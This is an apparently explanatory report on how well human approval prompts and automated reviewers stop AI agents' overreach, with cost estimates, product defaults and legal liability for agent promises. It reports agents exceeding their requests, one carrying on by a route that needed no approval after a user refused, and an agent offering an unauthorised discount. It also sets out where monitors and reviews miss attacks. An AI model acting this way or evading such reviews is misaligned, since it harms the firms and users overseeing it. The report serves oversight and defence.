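Their decisions varied a good deal by action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, while only seven let it announce the trip in a public post. For the other five kinds of overreach, about a third approved. The phone call was outside the request, but it was harmless and perhaps welcome, so users who allowed it had not necessarily missed anything. Excluding the call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

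A second group of 35 people first set standing permissions for the agent. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask first, or could never do it. This group blocked 97 of 245 attempts at overreach, or about 40%. After adjustment, that rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

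The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules turned 199 of the 245 attempts into approval prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, about two-thirds. Another 15 attempts went through automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the other 31.

It isn't clear why these participants approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw when the first group approved 40%. Selection explains some of the difference, because anyone who strongly objected to a kind of action could choose "never" and would then see no prompts about it. But selection can't explain all of it, since more overreach went ahead in total. Perhaps people who have just written a set of rules feel that they have already done the part that requires care, but Yan's experiment was not designed to test this.

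A "never" rule on private information would have blocked two kinds of overreach without blocking any necessary action. Participants could not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" instead. When the agent later asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed. Some participants also approved kinds of overreach they had ruled out minutes earlier. This happened in 24 of the 56 cases where a participant had answered "never" to a preliminary question about a kind of overreach and then got a prompt about it.

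Yan's figures may overstate how well human reviewers perform. Before the simulated day, every participant answered eight questions, several of which described the kinds of overreach to come, such as a public update "that you didn't ask for". This probably made them more alert. No real money or messages were at stake. The second group was small, and Yan recruited some of its members later without random assignment, although the result was similar among those the software had assigned at random.

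### Why are the catch rates so different?

Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of harmful actions, while people asked to approve every action in Yan's experiment stopped 59.6%. One difference is that Yan's participants read sentences such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers read shell commands. These are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, and they can be hard to interpret even for people who use them daily.

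*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of an online game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players did worst on "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, a log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server, but players approved the command 64.7% of the time. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer.

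Opaque commands are therefore harder to catch, but that can't be the main reason Anthropic's testers caught so few. Players stopped about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while the testers stopped 13.6% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

Session length explains only part of the difference between Yan's results and Anthropic's. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50. But even the testers who met the dangerous command early caught it only about 17% of the time. A long session can therefore explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not most of the gap between 17% and 60%.

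The kind of error matters more. Yan's participants could recognise overreach by remembering what they had asked for, which plainly didn't include the lounge pass. Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do and whether it could cause damage, while trying to finish a coding task.

Probably the largest difference is how often something was wrong:

| Test | What people read | Share of harmful actions | Harmful actions stopped |
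|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | Shell commands | One in each session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt, 20 volunteers | A short description | Half | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action, 34 people | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev, online game, over 40,000 plays | Shell commands | About a third | 66.3% |

People who see a harmful action every two or three prompts soon learn to look for one. The players also knew from the start that the game was about spotting threats. Their alertness led them to refuse harmless commands too, and they blocked a routine deletion of temporary files 45% of the time.

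*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that people searching images for a target miss far more targets when targets are rare. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and researchers have found it hard to reduce. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most of the misses to participants' attention drifting away from the task.

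For routine prompts, a firm should plan around the lower figures, although reading an approval prompt differs from searching an image and none of the four tests in the table varied only the share of harmful actions. A competent agent will make a serious mistake much less than once per session, so its user has even less reason to stay alert than Anthropic's testers had. Yan's figure is a better guide to a few prompts a day about things the user personally requested.

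### What people say about their own attention

Many programmers believe they read the prompts, so the 13.6% will surprise them. In a study from October 2026, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about approval, all of whom had noticed such prompts or weren't sure whether they had. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher.

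Of the practitioners, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention as long as dangerous requests look dangerous, but a dangerous command can have a harmless-looking name, such as "npm run analyze".

The interviews suggest why careful people stop reading what they approve. One practitioner said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another had three hours to deliver some work and decided to read nothing, test the result and ship it. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after noticing that the requests were all similar.

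Another interviewee did refuse approval several times, but this may not have stopped the agent. It eventually stopped asking and carried on, apparently by a route that needed no approval, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and other experiments suggest that people misjudge their own vigilance. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Beforehand, about three-quarters said they often checked AI output, and a similar share felt confident that they could spot problems. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% reported anything unusual afterwards, counting those who answered "unsure". The figure rose to 25% when an alert interrupted the work at the suspicious moment and required a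 response.

Participants with technical expertise noticed slightly less than the others under all three kinds of warning that Li and colleagues tried. The differences are too small to prove that expertise does harm, but a firm can't assume that giving the prompts to its IT staff will solve the problem. One participant described checking the first few items and, if they matched, trusting the rest. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. Participants often felt highly confident while missing the defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

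### What an approval prompt is worth

A firm can estimate whether a prompt is worth having by comparing the loss it prevents with the time it takes:

value of a prompt = (chance of an error × loss from the error × catch rate) − cost of the interruption

Suppose one action in 1,000 contains an error, each error costs $5,000, and a reviewer whose time costs $60 an hour spends 15 seconds on each prompt. These numbers are illustrative, though 15 seconds is reasonable because Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt, and the volunteers who saw the shortest prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues took about 16.

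The expected loss from an unchecked action is then $5,000 ÷ 1,000, or $5. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves $0.68 per prompt on average, and the interruption costs $0.25. The table shows the same calculation for other catch rates.

| Catch rate | Saving per prompt | Saving less the $0.25 interruption | Prompt pays for itself if errors are more frequent than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | $0.25 | $0.00 | 1 in 1,000 |
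| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | $0.68 | $0.43 | 1 in 2,720 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants who approved every action) | $2.98 | $2.73 | 1 in 11,920 |

At a 5% catch rate the prompt only breaks even, before counting the cost of reviewers refusing actions that were fine. If 3% of prompts end in refusal, as in Claude Code, and each needless refusal costs $5 in repeated work, that adds at most $0.15 per prompt. The true figure is lower because some refusals are justified, but even a smaller cost would make a break-even prompt lose money.

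The formula also treats each prompt separately, although each extra prompt may reduce the attention the reviewer gives the others. Suppose a day's work includes ten actions with an expected loss of $10 each (a 1 in 200 chance of a $2,000 mistake) and 50 with an expected loss of $0.30 each (a 1 in 100 chance of a $30 mistake). If the agent asks about all 60 and the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, the prompts save $15.64 and cost $15.00, a net saving of $0.64. If it asks only about the ten serious actions and the catch rate rises to 17%, the prompts save $17.00 and cost $2.50, a net saving of $14.50.

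That example assumes people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts, which Anthropic's data suggest but don't prove. If the catch rate stayed at 13.6%, the ten prompts would still leave $11.10.

An approval prompt can save more than it costs and still leave most of the risk in place. An error with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and a loss of $500,000, which could close a firm of forty people, has an expected loss of $50. A prompt that catches 13.6% of such errors costs $0.25 and reduces the expected loss by $6.80, leaving $43.20. For an error that large, the firm needs a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's attention, such as a cap on the payment card.

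### Which approvals to keep

A prompt pays for itself if its catch rate is at least the cost of the interruption divided by the expected loss. The next table shows this minimum rate for five things the administrator's agent might do, again with illustrative figures and a cost of $0.25 per prompt.

| Action | Chance of an error | Loss | Expected loss | Catch rate needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
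| Tell a supplier the opening hours | 1 in 200 | $10 | $0.05 | Impossible (over 100%) | Drop |
| Reorder the usual paper | 1 in 100 | $30 | $0.30 | 83% | Drop |
| Move a meeting that a director attends | 1 in 50 | $40 | $0.80 | 31% | Keep only if prompts are few |
| Accept a supplier's new price | 1 in 50 | $300 | $6.00 | 4% | Keep |
| Order something unusual | 1 in 200 | $2,000 | $10.00 | 2.5% | Keep |

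Moving the meeting is the hardest case to decide. Going by Yan's results, the administrator could plausibly catch more than 31% of mistakes with five readable prompts a day, but not with 60. At 60, the firm would do better to let the agent move the meeting and notify the director, who can object.

Claude Code's users reject so many plans that it also makes sense to ask for approval at the planning stage. For example, the administrator could be asked to approve the agent's list of proposed changes to the shared folder. That one decision replaces dozens of later ones, and the administrator can make it by comparing the list with the original request. Yan's participants did fairly well at this sort of comparison.

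The firm should drop prompts about actions that are easy to undo, and prompts that the reviewer can't understand. An office worker who has to approve a shell command mostly adds delay, and can later be blamed for approving it. When the reviewer can't judge an action, the firm has to rely instead on narrower access, a way to undo the action or an automated review. Some decisions need a person whatever the calculation shows, because the law or fairness to the people affected requires it, and that person needs far more than 15 seconds for each one.

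Yan's experiment is also a reason not to make "ask" the default answer. When the firm writes its standing permissions, somebody should try to change each "ask" to either "allow" up to a limit or "never". For example, the firm's rules allow the agent to order the usual paper up to a monthly limit, but never to change a supplier's bank details.

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. Its earlier article describes the alternative to automated review as *careful* human review, whereas the 13.6% figure is for ordinary clicking through approval prompts. Careful review needs someone with time set aside for it and few other prompts to answer.

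A firm can measure how often its own reviewers catch mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The administrator's firm could occasionally put a wrong price or recipient in an approval prompt and set the software to discard the action if the administrator approves it. The firm should tell the administrator about this practice beforehand, because doing so is fair and may help the administrator stay attentive. The paper also recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

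A small firm that tests its approvals by planting errors would get only a rough estimate of how many mistakes its administrator catches. If it planted 20 errors over a few months and the administrator caught three, the measured catch rate would be 15%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even at 38%, the administrator would be missing most mistakes.

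## Can an automated check replace human approval?

An automated check can replace much of the clicking through approval prompts, but it does badly when nobody has stated the limits it should apply. Anthropic tested its automated review on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had planted in its testers' approval prompts. The review blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and it did as well late in a session as at the start. But in tests with deliberately ambiguous requests, similar reviews let through more than half of the actions that went too far.

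### How auto mode works

Auto mode is a setting in Anthropic's products that replaces most approval prompts with automated review. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how Claude Code handles a tool call in this mode, roughly as follows:

1. The software applies any fixed rules that the user or organisation has written. A "deny" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule brings up an approval prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule usually lets the call run. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules so broad that they would permit almost any command.
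2. Most calls that only read data, and most edits to files in the project folder, run without review.
3. A second model reviews the rest. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 tool calls from its own staff, Anthropic found that the quick judgment alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.
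4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Users can't change these numbers, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so a prompt injection in them can't reach the reviewing model directly. A separate check scans those pages and files and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

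If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, this protection prevents the reviewing model from determining whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

By default, auto mode blocks agents from mass-deleting data in cloud storage, granting access, and transferring sensitive data to outsiders. It also blocks messages containing sensitive details that the user hasn't authorised the agent to share with that recipient. This could stop the office administrator's agent from telling a supplier that a colleague is in hospital, if the reviewing model classifies that detail as sensitive.

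A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous. Anthropic designed the review never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords outside, and organisations can add others to the list. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or do it by hand. But a model has to recognise the action, so these "hard denies" are weaker than a "deny" rule, which the software applies without a model.

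A limit that the user states only in conversation is even weaker. The reviewing model will block actions that conflict with the limit, but the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule when a limit must be guaranteed.

### OpenAI's Auto-review and fixed rules

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent can work freely. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which typically limits the agent to the current project and blocks network access by default. OpenAI's automated review handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

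*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

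A fixed rule needs no model at all. The table compares it with the two reviews, using OpenAI's *Auto-review* for the details of Codex.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | A fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Most actions other than reading and edits inside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and connector calls that need approval | Whatever the rule covers |
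| What it goes by | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus tool results and the agent's visible messages | Set facts such as the tool, amount or recipient |
| After repeated blocks | Manual approval after three in a row or twenty in a session | The agent's turn ends after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews | The rule keeps blocking |
| Main weakness | It can misjudge what the user authorised | It can misjudge this too | It can't interpret meaning |

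A payment card with a monthly cap will decline an order above the cap, however persuasive the agent's reason. But no fixed rule can reliably detect whether a friendly reply accepts a price rise. A firm can use fixed rules for amounts and recipients, and automated review for the rest.

### What the evidence supports

Of the 1,053 planted commands, the review blocked 800 that testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the review allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the review alone.

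In the earlier example of an error with a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $500,000, a check that caught 89% of errors would reduce the expected loss from $50 to $5.50. But that assumes the errors are as recognisable as the commands Anthropic planted.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary sessions.

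The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the review with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the review, and Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the review missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the stronger version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

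Less dramatic mistakes may be harder to catch. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the review missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Trębacz and colleagues report a similar result for Codex, whose review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of this kind.

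In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared the two companies' coding agents on prompt injection. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic, which commissioned the work, reports these results:

| Model | Without automated review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | 0.09% of attacks succeeded | None succeeded |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% succeeded | 5.83% succeeded |

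The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without the review, so their perfect score with it is weak evidence that the review helps. The OpenAI results are stronger evidence, since the review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser connection, which lacked safeguards found in both companies' browser products. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Willison most wants others to confirm the Claude models' perfect score.

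### When nobody has stated the limit

Some requests have a clear purpose but don't specify what the agent may act on. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a test built from 128 such requests. In one kind of task, the user asks the agent to clean up old experiment files without saying whose files it may delete. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own.

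In April 2026, Ji and colleagues found that Claude Code's auto mode let through 81% of the actions that the study's answer key ruled out. This was partly because auto mode doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still let through 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary work should produce far fewer misses.

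In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with three agents, including Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then resubmitted the same actions, with a sentence added to each request to state the limit.

| Agent | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved once the limit was stated |
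|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% |

With the original requests, none of the reviews blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The decisions also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 24 forbidden actions, Claude Code's review missed 13, 10 and 16. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't consistently help.

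These results are a little unfair to the reviews, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who hadn't been told the rule would have had to guess too, although a colleague might know that people in the team don't delete one another's files.

The last column is more useful to a firm. Stating the limit also reduced needless blocks to 2% or 3%. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks from the beginning with the limits stated, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, so an ordinary user's would probably be less exact. Still, "tidy the files I created in the Suppliers folder, and delete nothing" takes the administrator only a few seconds longer to type than "tidy the shared folder".

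An automated check can miss an action's hidden effects even when the user's request is clear. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for a command to update a database's structure, and auto mode allowed it. The command also deleted three tables of data. The paper's system, CAPER, first ran the command on a protected copy, detected that the database had shrunk and blocked the command. An office agent can't test an email in the same way, because the effect depends on what the recipient does.

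### Do the results carry over to emails and purchases?

Most of this evidence comes from coding, where sending something outside the project is a useful warning sign. Every email to a supplier goes outside the firm, so this sign can't distinguish harmful emails from harmless ones. A reviewer has to judge what the message means and whether the administrator has authority to send it.

The best evidence from everyday tasks comes from a third group in Yan's experiment. A model first reviewed the same 18 actions, let eight run and referred the other ten to the group's 44 participants. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, though seven cases are a small test.

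The participants then approved 46% of the overreach that the model had referred to them, so this group blocked 53.9% of it, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who approved every action themselves. The model's review cut the prompts from 18 to ten but left the decision to the people most likely to get it wrong. Blocking all ten actions automatically would have stopped every case of overreach, but also three actions the user needed.

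There is less evidence about payments. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode on a change to a rent payment. Auto mode allowed the correct change and refused two slightly wrong versions, which is encouraging, but that is only three decisions. In Yang and colleagues' banking and Slack tasks, Claude Code's review blocked about 12% of legitimate actions, while Codex's blocked 0.7%. A 12% rate would soon lead administrators to look for a way around the review.

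Yan also tested a model that sorts tools in advance, so that a rule such as "never spend money" covers every tool that can spend. Yan gave the model each tool's name, description and input format, then compared its labels for 120 tools with labels from three people. The model missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

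Yan also ran the model ten times on ten difficult tools, and it gave five of them different action labels on different runs. The test didn't include deliberately misleading descriptions, which would probably make the results worse. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to enforce limits by itself. A firm with a few connectors can avoid the problem by having a person list the tools that send messages or spend money.

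Anthropic is also cautious about office work. Its *Get started with Claude Cowork* advises users to watch closely and review what Claude does, or to consider manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the things Claude may not do in the browser in any mode.

For the administrator's firm, automated review is a sensible extra check on actions the agent is already allowed to take alone, such as answering questions about opening hours. It shouldn't replace the person who approves a new price, since the reviewing model usually lacks information about what the firm is willing to pay.

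### Can users see and steer the check?

Michael and Roesner object that users can hardly see or control automated reviewers, and they argue that a product should make clear when a model, not the user, is deciding about a permission. Their objection is now weaker for coding agents. OpenAI publishes the policy that Codex's reviewer follows, and organisations can replace part of it. Claude Code can display its built-in rules, and its users can review recently blocked actions. But the reason given for a block is usually just a category name, such as data exfiltration.

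The administrator has less use for any of this, because a published policy of several pages doesn't tell an office worker whether tomorrow's email to Marlow Seating will need approval. In Claude Cowork, even the names of the settings can mislead. This is how Anthropic describes the settings for a connector's tools:

| Setting | In Manual mode | In Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | The tool runs | The tool runs without automated review, unless the connector marks it as destructive |
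| Needs approval | A person approves each use | The tool runs unless automated review flags the action |
| Always ask | A person approves each use | A person approves each use |
| Blocked | The tool doesn't run | The tool doesn't run |

In Auto mode, an automated review can approve "Needs approval" actions without a person. "Always allow" skips even that review, so someone who chose it to avoid prompts may have less protection than they expect.

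### How a product update can end human approval

Auto mode was optional when Anthropic introduced it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it began as a research preview for Team plan customers, and the company recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default.

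In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional on its Enterprise plan but planned to make it the default there within about a month. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data covered by the US law HIPAA still start in Manual mode.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the change to office work by making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It would email Enterprise administrators before making the same change on their plans. For now, new Cowork tasks on Enterprise plans still start in Manual mode, except in the side panel of the Chrome browser.

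Suppose the administrator's firm is on the Team plan. Its policy requires "human approval" before the agent emails a supplier, and the administrator has set the sending tool to "Needs approval". If nobody has chosen a mode, new tasks may start in Auto after the update. The agent could then send an email that no person has approved, even though nobody at the firm has changed the policy or the "Needs approval" setting.

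The firm's account owner can prevent this. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes two switches, both on by default. One makes Auto mode available to members, and the other lets new tasks start in it. Turning off only the second isn't enough, because members can still switch to Auto mode during a session. A separate setting can require approval for connector tools that change things, but the firm should test how that setting works with Auto mode before relying on it.

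If the firm wants automated review for minor actions, it can leave Auto mode on and set the sending tool to "Always ask". Anthropic is introducing this option gradually, so not every account has it. For that tool, the person's answer replaces the automated review instead of adding a second check. One click on "Always allow" cancels the setting. Letting the agent save drafts but not send them is safer, because it doesn't depend on the mode.

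A policy should therefore define approval and name the person who may change how it works:

> A named person must read and approve these messages before the agent sends them. Automated review does not count as approval. Only the managing director may change the agent's permission mode, its default or the settings for tools that send messages or spend money. The managing director must record the date and reason for each change.

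The administrator shouldn't make this decision, because they save time whenever an approval prompt is removed. The rule should also cover the provider's changes. If the provider changes a default, the account owner should restore the old setting until the managing director has decided whether to accept the new one.

A small firm may get no email about the change, so someone also has to check for it. Once a month, and after any notice of an update, the account owner can start a new task and ask the agent to send a test message to the owner's address. If the message arrives without an approval prompt, the firm no longer has the approval step its policy requires.

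## Who is responsible for what an agent does?

Suppose nobody at the firm noticed the provider's update, and the administrator's agent now sends email without anyone's approval. One evening a regular customer asks whether the firm can lower the price of a $10,000 order. At seven the next morning the agent replies, from the administrator's address, that regular customers get 20% off, a discount the firm has never offered. The customer accepts at eleven, and $2,000 is in dispute.

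The administrator, the firm, the agent's provider and the mail service all had a part in this. The customer will almost certainly turn to the firm, which made the sale. Whether the firm can pass on any of the loss depends on contracts and workplace rules that the customer has never seen.

### Does the promise bind the firm?

About 25 years ago, US law ruled out the defence that no person made the promise. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Under UETA, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or another electronic agent, even if nobody on its side saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise prevents anyone from denying a contract's validity merely because an electronic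 agent helped form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

That condition matters more now than it did in 2000, because a language model can write a promise that its owner never considered, while ordering systems then accepted only what their owners had programmed them to accept. Whether such a promise counts as the firm's is a matter of ordinary contract law.

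Software is not an agent in law, because a legal agent is a person or company with authority to act for another. *Artificial acceptance*, by the British law firm Cripps, therefore treats an AI system as an instrument through which its user acts, and concludes that the user has to accept the risk of a tool with some autonomy. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) takes a similar view of US law. In its example, a dog that fetches beer for its owner starts making trips the owner never ordered, and the owner still has to pay for the beer. For a chatbot, McDermott says the test is whether customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it to deal with them.

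*The Bot Gave Away the Store* makes the same point in terms of authority. Actual authority is what the business allowed the chatbot to do, and apparent authority is what the business led customers to believe it could do. The administrator's agent had no actual authority to offer discounts. But the customer had asked about price and received an ordinary email from the person who usually handles their orders, so they had less reason to doubt it than someone typing into a chat window marked "AI" would.

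The size of the promise also matters, because courts are reluctant to enforce one that the customer must have recognised as a mistake. In the dispute that prompted the article, a British business's chatbot gave a customer 80% off, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A 20% discount for a regular customer is much easier to believe. That customer's position would be far weaker if they had got the discount by hiding an instruction in their own email.

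### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later disputes

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an early case about a chatbot's promise. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after their grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, but the airline's staff later refused the discount because passengers had to apply before they flew. Moffatt claimed about 880 Canadian dollars, the difference between the regular fare and the bereavement fare.

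Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* quotes the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's defence, which was in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this. According to GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*, it held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came "from a static page or a chatbot".

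GZERO Media's report that the airline has to honour its chatbot's promises goes further than the decision. Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that Moffatt won $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

Whether the email formed a contract affects how much the firm owes. Suppose the customer turned down a rival's quote of $9,200 because of the agent's email, and the rival has since withdrawn the quote. If the email formed a contract, the customer can insist on paying $8,000 instead of the full price of $10,000, a saving of $2,000. A claim for negligent misrepresentation generally covers only what the customer lost by relying on the email, which is the $800 difference between the rival's quote and the firm's full price.

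*Moffatt* is also a modest precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes, and its decisions don't bind the courts.

A Chinese court has since ruled for the company behind a chatbot. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, describes a user, Liang, who asked about universities for a sibling. The chatbot gave the wrong location for a campus, insisted it was right and offered to bet 100,000 yuan on it. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the offer showed no legal intent and that the developer did not have to pay. This is compatible with *Moffatt*, although the legal systems differ. Air Canada was using a chatbot to deal with its own customers about its own fares, while the developer in Hangzhou supplied a general-purpose chatbot and was not selling university places.

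Disputes over what an agent did also arise outside court. Tarantas News' *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations* retells a CBC News report about a Toronto dealer whose AI, called Quinn, made a customer an offer about $7,000 away from the real price. A salesperson then told the customer there was no offer. A lawyer told CBC that the case fits the reasoning in *Moffatt*, though a customer who has not paid or given anything up may have lost little. Regulators can also step in. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Katie Hass, director of Utah's consumer protection division, rejects "the chatbot did it" as an excuse for deceptive practices.

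All of these disputes involved chatbots that customers approached, not an agent writing from an employee's mailbox. The firm would probably do no better than Air Canada, because the firm's customer had even less warning.

### What the provider's terms put on the user

If the firm has to give the discount, it may try to recover the $2,000 from the agent's provider. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with it, "including actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems". A user is any person or business that submits inputs, so both the administrator and the firm may qualify.

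The clause makes users responsible only for breaches of the policy, and an honest mistake about a discount breaks none of the policy's prohibitions. Anthropic imposes the penalties, such as a warning or the loss of an account, and the clause doesn't cover who owes the customer money.

The commercial contract governs compensation, which may be small. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. On a $20-a-month plan, such a cap would be $240, or 12% of the firm's loss, even if the firm could prove that the provider was at fault. The 12-month figure is second-hand, so the firm would need to check its own contract.

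Anthropic asks more of users when an agent's recommendation could affect someone's job, credit, housing or health. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it and remains responsible for its accuracy. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. The rule covers a ranking of job applicants, for example, but not a discount. Where the law permits, the policy waives the review for a few decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full.

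Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids, for example, using an agent to access or change another person's account with their stored credentials without authorisation. An administrator could do this by accident if a director had once signed in to the purchasing site on the administrator's computer and the browser had saved the login.

The mail service is the least responsible, because it received a valid token with permission to send and could not have known the firm's prices. The firm would have a stronger complaint if the service had accepted a token issued for something else.

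### What institutions put on their staff

The University of Vermont's IT department tells staff to treat an agent's actions as their own, and as equivalent to those of "the person or system account that authorized it". Staff must also not let an agent do anything they aren't authorised to do themselves. Under this guidance, the administrator, who can't offer discounts, is responsible for an agent that offered one.

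The wording leaves a gap when an agent has its own account, as the firm's agent ideally should. The rule then attributes the email to a system account, which can't explain the email or correct the settings, so a person still has to be responsible for the account.

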